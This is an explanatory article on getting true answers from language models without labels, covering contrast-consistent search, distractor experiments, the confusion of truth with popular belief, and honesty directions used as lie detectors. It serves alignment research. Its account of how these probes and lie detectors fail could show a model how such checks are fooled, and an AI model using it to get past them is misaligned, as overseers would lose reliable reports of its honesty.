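# Separating what a language model knows from what is commonly believed, without labels

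## Truth, popular belief and methods that use no labels

Label-free elicitation, also called unsupervised elicitation, means getting correct answers from a language model without giving it any human-supplied correct answers to learn from. It would mainly be used on questions that people get wrong or cannot judge. The main danger is that a method may elicit common beliefs that its users mistake for the truth.

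The true answer to a question, the answer most people would give and the answer a particular speaker would give can all differ. For example, swallowed watermelon seeds do not grow in the stomach, where the acid alone would make it hard for a seedling to survive, according to The Takeout's *What Creep Made Up The Thing About Watermelon Seeds Sprouting*. But many people heard as children that the seeds would sprout, as Thairath Online's *Debunking the Myth* (2026) reports, and most of a class of six-year-olds might well say that they do. A parent who wants a child to spit the seeds out may say the same without believing it. The three answers are easy to confuse because they agree on most questions, such as "Are cats mammals?"

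Models are usually taught a task with labels, which are the answers that people attach to training examples. If the people who write the labels believe that the seeds sprout, the training set marks "yes" as correct, and a model that learns the set well learns the mistake. Hiring more annotators reduces careless errors but does not correct a belief they share. Training on human ratings has a related weakness. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained on human approval may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

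Annotators can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with superstition. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a pretrained model that learned from correct labels was right on 80%. The human labels were perfectly consistent, so checking them for contradictions would not have exposed the errors.

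Using no labels removes that source of error, but the model can still learn human errors from the human writing it was trained on. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in a model's training text. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. GPT-3 is long out of date, but any system that predicts human text does better if it predicts human mistakes too.

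In the same experiments, GPT-3's answers changed with the character, meaning the speaker whose point of view the model simulates. With an ordinary trivia prompt, it answered 20.4% of the questions truthfully. That figure rose to 58.1% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith and included instructions to avoid common myths, and fell to 12.5% when the prompt opened with answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. The professor result calls for some caution because "I have no comment" counted as truthful. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% with the trivia prompt to 21.4% with the professor prompt.

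### What there is to read in a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A base model, or pretrained model, has been trained only to make these predictions. Companies turn base models into chat assistants by training them further on human demonstrations and ratings. Wen and colleagues note that the Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements. A chat model's answers therefore already reflect human labels, so a base model provides a cleaner test of a label-free method.

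Zero-shot prompting is the simplest way to get an answer. It poses the question and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It needs no labels, but it returns whatever answer is likely in text, which is how imitative falsehoods arise. On three benchmarks, Wen and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt. Few-shot prompting puts several answered examples before the question, so that the model continues the pattern. If people supplied the correct answers for those examples, the method uses labels.

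For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, may correspond to a direction in that space. A probe is a small classifier that predicts such a property from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

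Researchers normally use labelled examples to find the weights. The methods below try to locate the model's own knowledge in its activations without labels. Here, the model's own knowledge means information that lets it answer correctly regardless of what a person or character would say. Researchers disagree about whether there is one distinct thing of that kind.

### Contrast-consistent search

Most of this work began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues. CCS relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

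The method first writes each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers. "Do swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach? Yes" is x⁺, and the same question followed by "No" is x⁻, which together form a contrast pair. The method runs the model on both and records the model's activations at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two halves is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is of no interest. To get rid of it, CCS computes the average activation of all the "Yes" halves and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" halves with their own average. An idealised case shows why this helps. Suppose the activations of the two halves were

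c + w + tv and c − w − tv,

where c stands for the content of the question, w for the effect of the last word, v for the direction of truth, and t is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. With as many yes-questions as no-questions, t averages zero. Subtracting the group averages then removes w and leaves tv alone. If every question had the answer yes, t would be 1 throughout, and the subtraction would wipe out truth along with the last word.

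Results from real models only partly match this reasoning. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on one-sided sets of solutions to maths problems. CCS performed worse when all the solutions were correct, as predicted, but not when they were all incorrect, which they describe as surprising.

Next comes the probe, which gives each half a score p between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the statement is true. The method adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

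consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by scoring everything 0.5. The confidence term is small only when at least one of the scores is close to zero, so it penalises that solution. A probe could minimise the confidence term by scoring everything 0, but the consistency term penalises this.

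Take the watermelon pair and suppose the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.2 and "No" a score of 0.9. The consistency term is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss for the pair is 0.05. The two scores imply slightly different probabilities that the answer is yes, 0.2 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so CCS averages them:

½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = 0.15

That is below 0.5, and the answer is no. The table sets this pair beside three others.

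| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the models, excluding one that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Zero-shot prompting averaged 67.2% with its threshold adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side, and a probe trained on the true labels averaged 83.7%. The datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday common sense, but none was a collection of popular misconceptions.

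A more relevant experiment tried to make a model's output differ from what its activations contain. Placing absurdly wrong answers before the question cut UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS probe therefore seems to detect something other than what the model would output. However, Burns and colleagues report that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's processing more than it steered the model toward wrong answers.

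### The principal-component shortcut

Burns and colleagues also describe a simpler method that uses contrast pairs without a loss. After subtracting the group averages, it takes the difference between the two halves of each pair. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Each question is labeled "yes" or "no" according to which side of zero its difference falls along that direction.

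In the idealised case above, everything the two halves share cancels and the difference is 2tv, so the direction of greatest spread is the direction of truth. On the real datasets, this shortcut scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, discuss Scott Emmons's observation that the shortcut is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS. They take this to mean that the contrast pairs account for much of CCS's performance and the consistency loss may add little, which seems right.

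### Which end is true

Both methods find a line through activation space but don't identify which end means "true". In the first two rows of the table, swapping the scores changes the answer from no to yes but leaves the loss at 0.05. A principal component has the same ambiguity because the activations have equal spread along a direction and its opposite.

Published tests usually use the true labels to choose between the two readings. Burns and colleagues score a probe under both readings and report the better accuracy, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues pick the reading with the higher AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also use the layer at which CCS does best on an unmodified maths dataset, and that choice requires the true labels too.

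Reporting the better reading would raise the expected score of a probe that guesses at random only slightly, from 50% to about 52% on 400 test questions. The effect is much larger for a probe that is systematically backwards. A probe that is right on 30% of questions is reported as 70% accurate, but a user without labels would have no way of knowing to reverse its answers.

In principle, a user could work out which side of the probe means "true" without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. One is true and the other false, so the compound "both of these hold" is false, and the side the probe puts it on is the false side. They describe this as a possibility and use labels in their own evaluations. The test would not distinguish false statements from commonly disbelieved ones, because people who accept one statement and reject the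 other also reject the compound.

### Salience and the popularity confound

Salience is how prominent a feature is in a model's activations or predictions. For linear methods, it is roughly the variance along the feature's direction, which the principal-component shortcut maximizes. Burns and colleagues argue that truth is salient, citing as evidence that the shortcut works and that CCS sometimes does well when trained on a single contrast pair. Label-free methods cannot find a concept that is not salient. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Their method, which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model's predictions, recovered the preference no better than chance.

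The opposite problem is a distractor, a feature other than truth that a method may pick up because it is more salient. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the candidates. There is good reason to expect a popular-belief feature, which tracks whether people commonly believe a claim. Text on the internet comes from people with beliefs, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model predicts that text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitions hold. Such a feature also respects negation, since people who think the seeds grow will deny that they don't, so CCS cannot use negation to rule it out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss.

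In an idealised case, a small difference in feature length decides whether the top principal component follows truth or popular belief where the two disagree. Suppose popular belief has its own direction, at right angles to truth, the two agree on 90 of 100 questions, half the answers are yes under each, and nothing else varies. If the belief feature is 10% longer than the truth feature, the top principal component is a mixture of both. Its scores, in units of the truth feature's length, are about ±2.97 on the 90 agreed questions and only about ±0.32 on the 10 disputed ones, but all ten disputed scores have the sign of the popular answer. If the truth feature is longer, all ten have the sign of the true answer.

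The popularity confound is the mistake of concluding that a method has found truth when it has found popular belief. This mistake is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy, because a detector that tracks only popularity scores 90% on those same 100 questions.

| Detector | Right on the 90 agreed | Right on the 10 disputed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, no errors | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Popularity, no errors | 90 | 0 | 90% |
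| Truth, 12% random errors | about 79 | about 9 | 88% |

Only the 10 disputed questions distinguish the two kinds of detector, so ranking methods by overall accuracy will place the popularity detector above a slightly noisy truth detector. Lower scores are also hard to interpret. On this set, an accuracy of 71.2% could come from a truth detector that gets about 7 of the disputed questions right or from a noisy popularity detector that gets about 2 right.

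Lin and colleagues edited one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 gave the false answer that fortune cookies come from China, but it correctly answered the United States when the question was changed to chocolate chip cookies. Larger models were generally less truthful on the original questions but more truthful on the edited ones, so a benchmark made only of edited questions would have shown truthfulness improving steadily with model size.

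Measuring accuracy on disputed questions to within about five percentage points takes about 400 of them. If one ordinary question in ten is disputed, finding that many by chance takes about 4,000 questions. Researchers therefore collect misconceptions on purpose, as Lin and colleagues did with their 817 questions. On a test where the popular answer is always wrong, a detector that tracks only popularity gets every question wrong, but it scores 100% if the sign is chosen to give the better score. Researchers can avoid this error by fixing the sign on questions where truth and the rival feature agree, then scoring the disputed ones separately. Farquhar and colleagues did this in an experiment with a character who answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. They fixed the sign using only the texts that were not about companies.

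## Why a consistency test can accept the wrong feature

CCS trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite scores, because truth behaves this way. That is a reason to trust the probe only if few other features behave the same way. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that a great many do. In their view, the label-free methods of the time found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations rather than knowledge, and more sophisticated methods would probably have similar trouble.

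Part of this argument is mathematical and applies to any model. The rest comes from experiments on models from 2022 and earlier, which are long out of date. Those experiments show how label-free methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on a current model.

### Two theorems about the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to each question, even a rule unrelated to the right answer. For example, h could be 1 whenever the question contains an even number of letters. The first theorem is that, for every such h, some probe gives exactly the same answers as h and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

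The proof consists of writing that probe down. Let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

averaged prediction: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both terms of the loss are squares, so no probe can do better than zero.

"Do swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach?" has 42 letters, so the letter-counting probe would score "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, giving the wrong answer with complete confidence and zero loss. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and for each of them some probe has the same zero loss as the probe that answers every question correctly.

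The second theorem covers real probes, which output scores between 0 and 1 and rarely satisfy either term exactly. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. It keeps the first probe's scores wherever they already give the desired answer and replaces each score p with 1 − p elsewhere. For the watermelon pair in the previous section, scores of 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.8 and 0.1, and the averaged prediction moves from 0.15 to 0.85.

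The consistency term for that pair stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, from 0.2² to 0.1², because it looks only for scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the loss and prove the theorem for a corrected version:

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

This is 0.1² both before and after the change. The correction makes little difference to the argument, because swapping a pair's two scores also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss unchanged.

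Neither theorem shows that CCS will learn a bad probe. The theorems cover all possible functions from texts to scores, but CCS normally trains a linear probe, which can express a feature reliably only if the activations represent it linearly. For example, a model probably has no direction for whether a text has an even number of letters. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any pattern of answers on its training questions, but an arbitrary pattern would not carry over to new questions.

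According to Farquhar and colleagues, the probe CCS learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and they know of no robust argument that any of these will lead to truth. The theorems still undermine the claim that CCS finds truth because of what its loss measures. If the activations contain both truth and some other feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth.

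### Banana and Shed

To test whether this happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues planted a meaningless feature in a dataset of IMDb film reviews, where the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The two prompts in each contrast pair contained the same review, followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. In the modified version, they added the same word to the end of both prompts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

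They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and took the activations from layer 30 of 80. They trained CCS on these from 50 random starting points. For comparison, they also ran the principal-component shortcut and k-means, a standard method that sorts the differences between the halves into two clusters.

All three methods identified sentiment well on the ordinary prompts. When the prompts included the extra word, "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The shortcut and k-means separated the two words with high accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their starting weights, but they split into two groups, and a substantial number separated the words perfectly. Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss, which would have hidden such a split.

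The activations still contained information about sentiment. A probe trained on the correct labels continued to work well, and a plot of the activations showed the reviews grouped by sentiment as well as by the final word, though the grouping by word was more prominent.

This result needs explaining, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same score and do badly on consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may have a separate direction for a combination of two features, such as whether the text contains "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". They cite evidence that models represent such combinations.

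An idealised version of the experiment shows why such a direction causes trouble. Let L be 1 if the half contains the label "positive" and −1 if it contains "negative". Let W be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let S be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Suppose the activations are

c + La + Wb + LWd + LSv,

where c stands for the content of the review, a and b for the directions of the label and the extra word, d for the direction of their combination and v for the direction of truth. LS is 1 when the label fits the review, so it marks whether the statement is true.

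Subtracting the group averages removes La, as intended. Taking the difference between the two halves then cancels c and Wb, because both halves share them. What remains is

2(Wd + Sv).

The planted word reappears in the same role as the sentiment. If d is longer than v and perpendicular to it, the direction of greatest spread separates "Banana" from "Shed". A general correction that removes LW but keeps LS would be hard to design, since each is just a match between the label and something else in the prompt.

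The result was less clean for some combinations of model and dataset. Farquhar and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern with Chinchilla on BoolQ, which asks questions about short passages, although accuracy there was not high to begin with. On DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic, the shortcut and k-means still predicted the correct answers well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, though some of its CCS probes also learned the planted word.

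### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely contain anything as obvious as a stray "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, either positive or negative. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?", followed by "I think it is positive" in one version and "I think it is negative" in the other.

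On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. The older T5-11B model behaved similarly, and both models were given a single mention of her verdict. One mention had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers used five.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word. This explanation is much simpler than the natural conclusion that the probes found Alice's belief, and it fits the results equally well. In the notation above, if A is 1 when Alice's verdict is "positive" and −1 when it is "negative", then LA is 1 exactly when the two words match. A model could represent that match without representing Alice as someone with beliefs.

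The prompt's wording is also unusually favourable to Alice. If everyone copies her answers, a good language model should predict that the next speaker will copy them too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an opinion in the prompt can displace the intended answer, but weak evidence that CCS finds what a character believes.

Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on six smaller models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the first experiment, they drew random words from a standard collection. The table gives Mistral-7B's average accuracy on the true sentiment without their proposed remedy, which is to normalise each cluster separately.

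| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| Principal-component shortcut | 51% | 68% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 94% | 85% |

The effect of the random words replicated well, with both label-free methods close to chance. The Alice result replicated only in part. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few of them followed Alice's opinion. The rest tracked neither sentiment nor her opinion, which is a different failure from the one in Chinchilla. In the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The experiment with the character who answers wrongly about companies, whose opinion the probes had to infer, did not replicate.

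An irrelevant feature can make these methods fail in several models, but the evidence that they tend to recover a character's opinion comes mainly from the models in the original experiments.

### How the methods come to find prominent features

The connection between consistency and prominence follows from a short piece of algebra. Choose a direction in activation space, and let X and Y be the positions of the "yes" and "no" halves of a pair along it. The principal-component shortcut looks for the direction on which X − Y varies most. Since the method has already subtracted the group averages, X and Y both average zero, and Laurito and colleagues expand the variance as

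Var(X − Y) = (E[X²] + E[Y²]) − 2E[XY],

where E means the average over all pairs. They call the sum in brackets the confidence part, because it is large when the halves lie far from zero. They call −2E[XY] the consistency part, because it is positive when the halves tend to lie on opposite sides. EleutherAI, a research group whose follow-up to CCS began in 2023, used the same expansion to argue that the shortcut is better motivated than it first appears. The shortcut has no explicit consistency term, but it still gives some weight to negation.

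The test can accept the wrong feature because both parts grow with a feature's size. Suppose X and Y are always 1 or −1 along a strong direction and 0.5 or −0.5 along a weaker one.

| Direction | Confidence part | Consistency part | Var(X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, halves always opposite | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong, halves unrelated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong, halves always equal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak, halves always opposite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

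The shortcut excludes features that have the same value in both halves, because they score zero. But a weak direction that is perfectly consistent under negation can still have less variance than a strong direction whose two halves are unrelated. If truth were the weak direction, the shortcut would not select it.

The algebra is exact for the shortcut but only suggestive for CCS, which first converts positions into scores between 0 and 1. However, the confidence term of CCS also favors larger features. Suppose a probe totals 1 for one half of a pair and −1 for the other. The usual conversion gives scores of about 0.73 and 0.27, and a confidence term of about 0.07. With the same weights, a feature twice as large gives totals of 2 and −2, scores of about 0.88 and 0.12, and a confidence term of about 0.014. The consistency term is zero in both cases, so the larger feature has about a fifth of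 the loss.

Doubling the weights would make up for the smaller feature's size. The larger feature's advantage therefore depends on details of training that the theorems leave open, including how large the weights are at the start and when training stops.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the role of each term by removing the other. They used the corrected, symmetric confidence term and trained probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points, on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well.

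| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Product reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing consistency, the property that was supposed to identify truth, lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points on average, while removing confidence lowered it by between 26 and 35. Consistency-only probes still did badly when Schouten and Bloem used other methods to stop them from giving every statement a score of 0.5, which is the usual reason given for including the confidence term. They also found that, on film reviews, the confidence term drew the probes' weights towards the directions of greatest variance, while with consistency alone the weights had almost no component along them.

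If the activations barely vary along some direction, the two halves of a contrast pair nearly cancel there whatever the direction represents, so the cancellation is not evidence that the test has found the right feature. The test should therefore measure how well the halves cancel relative to how much they vary. The confidence term does this only crudely, and it biases the test towards prominent features even when the intended feature is not one of them.

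Other results support this. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the shortcut agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. EleutherAI weighted variance and negation consistency separately, among other terms, and tested the resulting probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in some contexts. The variance term helped, while the negation term was harmful on average across layers, though all the effects were small.

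A consistency test can accept the wrong feature even when no one has planted a distractor. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, on which CCS averaged 59% accuracy with activations from the answer token. They used a variant of CCS that has an exact solution and ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of each contrast pair oppose each other. The top direction seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, one item about a host serving dinner offered a choice between guests who went hungry and guests who were gracious. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem identified the pleasantness feature by reading the most extreme examples, so that label is their interpretation. They also needed the true answers to tell that the second direction was better.

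### Popular belief respects negation too

Popular belief fits this pattern more naturally than "Banana" does. Let L now be 1 for the half that ends in "Yes" and −1 for the half that ends in "No", and let B be 1 if most people would answer yes and −1 if they would answer no. The product LB is 1 for the half that gives the popular answer and −1 for the half that doesn't, so the two halves always have opposite values.

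If the popular-belief feature has length b, the two halves lie at bB and −bB along its direction. The confidence and consistency parts of the variance are each 2b², for a total of 4b². The same calculation for a truth feature of length t gives a total of 4t². Negation consistency doubles both totals, so the longer feature still has the larger one. Which feature is longer depends on the model and the prompt, not on logic.

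Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist. They grant that future methods could avoid trivial distractors such as "Banana" by testing properties of knowledge beyond negation. But they speculate that the beliefs of simulated speakers would still satisfy the added constraints, because a powerful model can simulate many speakers and a speaker's beliefs will have the same consistency properties as knowledge. They also reject the reply that a model contains only a few such features, which researchers could check one by one.

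I would be a mistake to read this as proof that label-free methods find popular belief.

None of the experiments above tested whether popular belief is more prominent than truth in a particular model. They involved the tone of film reviews, random words and an invented expert, and on ordinary prompts the same methods often recovered the intended answer. They do show that a more prominent feature can displace the right answer with no sign of the error in the loss. Testing whether popular belief is more prominent than truth requires questions on which the two disagree.

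The concern remains in newer work. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the blog version of their paper, that no technique they tried performed reliably on all three of their challenges. To separate truth from popular belief without labels, a method needs either a property that truth has and popular belief lacks, or some way to make truth more prominent than popular belief.

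## Contrasting informed and misinformed characters

A language model's answer to a factual question, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, may change with the speaker even though the correct answer does not. GPT-3 gave fewer truthful answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist than in the style of a professor. Some proposals for isolating a model's own knowledge use this difference by keeping the question the same, changing the speaker, and comparing what the model does.

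The idea assumes that the model draws on the same facts for every speaker. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes three possibilities. First, each character's knowledge might be present in the activations only while that character is speaking, so no probe could read a doctor's answer while a misinformed uncle talks. Second, every character's knowledge might be readable all the time. Third, under the "Chameleon" hypothesis, the model always represents either the truth or the view of some typical character, and adjusts it to suit the speaker.

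The "or" in the Chameleon hypothesis matters because a typical character in human text would share typical human misconceptions. A view that stays the same when the speaker changes could therefore still be the popular one. Researchers also dispute whether a model has any views apart from those of its characters.

### Prompting for a careful expert

The simplest procedure is to attribute the answers to someone knowledgeable. The user writes an introduction about a careful expert, adds the question, and takes the model's answer. With a label-free probe, the user puts the same introduction before both halves of each contrast pair and trains the probe on the resulting activations.

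Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' collection of misconceptions. They gave the model each question with a randomly chosen right or wrong answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "professor" version of the prompt began with the Professor Smith introduction that Lin and colleagues had used with GPT-3. This introduction includes instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "literal" version kept the instructions but left out the professor.

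The label-free methods, especially the principal-component shortcut and k-means, did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less consistent on two T5 models, one of which mostly performed at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the instructions irrelevant to what the model knows, so they should not affect a method that had found knowledge. That seems a little strict, because instructions can clarify what a question means. A question about what happens when you break a mirror could be about the superstition or the glass, and an instruction to read it literally makes clear that it is about the glass. When Laurito and colleagues looked through TruthfulQA by hand, they found so many ambiguous questions that they doubted results based on it. They also repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, but the results varied too much from probe to probe to support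 a conclusion.

They therefore switched to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy under the three prompts.

| Method | Plain | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-component shortcut | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
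| Zero-shot prompting | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The professor character contributed little. The instructions alone produced the shortcut's entire improvement of 13 percentage points, and adding the character improved CCS by another three points.

The labelled probe did equally well under every prompt, so the right answer was about as linearly decodable from the activations with the plain prompt as with the others. The model's own answers were no better than with the plain prompt, and they were worse with the professor prompt. The most likely explanation is that the instructions made the right answer more prominent, which the shortcut depends on. This is one of the more encouraging results for label-free methods, because it suggests that adding a sentence or two to the prompt can change which feature they find.

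This result is weaker evidence about popular belief. The accuracies cover the whole dataset, so the gain could have come from claims on which truth and common opinion agree or from claims on which they differ. The instructions also name the mistake to avoid, and a user can mention common myths in this way only if they know to expect that kind of error.

Expert prompts also have a more basic limit, which is that a model trained to predict text will give the answer it predicts an expert would give. If experts share a mistake, or nobody has yet written down the right answer, imitating an expert perfectly does not help, even if the model has the information to do better.

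### Subtracting one speaker from another

A second procedure looks for a direction in the model's activations instead of relying on what one character says. It places a question and an answer after a description of an informed speaker and records the activations at the last token. It then replaces the description with one of a misinformed speaker, changes nothing else, and records the activations again. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a difference for that question. The average of many such differences, or their principal component, is the candidate truth direction.

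In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested a similar procedure that contrasts instructions rather than characters. They gave chat models true statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of the response, subtracted one set from the other, and took the principal component of the differences as a direction for honesty.

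On new examples, that direction was over 90% accurate at identifying which instruction the model had received. This does not measure how well it separates true statements from false ones, and a direction could score well without containing any information about the facts.

A short calculation shows why this is a problem for the whole approach. Keep L and B from the previous section, for the half of the contrast pair and the popular answer. Let T be the correct answer and K the speaker's answer, also written as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let S be 1 for the informed speaker and −1 for the misinformed one. Suppose the activations are

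c + L(Tv + Bp + Kk) + Sr,

where c stands for the content of the question, v for the direction of truth, p for popular belief, k for the speaker's belief, and r for how expert the speaker is. If K₁ is the informed speaker's answer and K₂ the misinformed speaker's, subtracting the second set of activations from the first leaves

L(K₁ − K₂)k + 2r.

Contrasting the two speakers removes popular belief, as intended, but it also removes truth, because both are the same for the two speakers. Only differences between the speakers themselves remain.

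Much of this difference may reflect expertise rather than belief. When the two speakers agree, K₁ − K₂ is zero and only 2r is left. Suppose they disagree on 10 questions out of 100. Averaging over the "Yes" and "No" halves then cancels the belief term and leaves 2r. The principal component may not do better than averaging. Zou and colleagues first reverse the sign of every other difference, which keeps the constant 2r in the data. If k and r are at right angles and the sign reversals are unrelated to the answers, the variance is 4r² along r and only 0.1 × 4k² along k, where r and k stand for the lengths of the two directions. The first principal component would follow the speaker's belief only if k were more than √10, or about 3.2, times r.

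An expert-minus-layman contrast may therefore recover expert reputation, meaning how much a passage resembles expert writing. Such a direction could give a high score to "Habitual knuckle cracking precipitates degenerative joint disease", which is false but sounds like something a rheumatologist would write, and a low score to "Cracking your knuckles is fine". Subtracting the average difference beforehand would remove r but leave the direction of the speaker's belief, which gives the right answer only when that belief is correct.

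Truth can remain after the subtraction if the model represents it more strongly for one speaker than for the other. If its length were 1 for the expert and 0.5 for the layman, the difference would include 0.5LTv. This is plausible, since Professor Smith's instructions seem to have had a similar effect on Mistral-7B. But popular belief could also remain if the model represented it more strongly for one of the speakers.

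Zou and colleagues report what looks like the reputation problem, but they interpret it more favourably. They built a lie detector from their honesty direction and ran it on a story about a student who has thrown away a teacher's gradebook. In one answer the model reported the student's real grade and said it might be tempting to lie "and say that I did better". The detector flagged those words, although the model was not lying. Zou and colleagues interpret this as the detector also responding to activity associated with lying. For a user checking whether a claim is true, it means that the direction responds to the subject of dishonesty as well as to dishonest statements.

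The best evidence for subtraction is another experiment, in which they used the differences to change a model's answers. They ran each input with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own activations while it processed the input. They tested this on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. The table gives accuracy for two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

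| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Same honesty direction added to every input | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Difference recomputed for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Model fine-tuned to imitate the recomputed difference | 42.3% | 47.5% |

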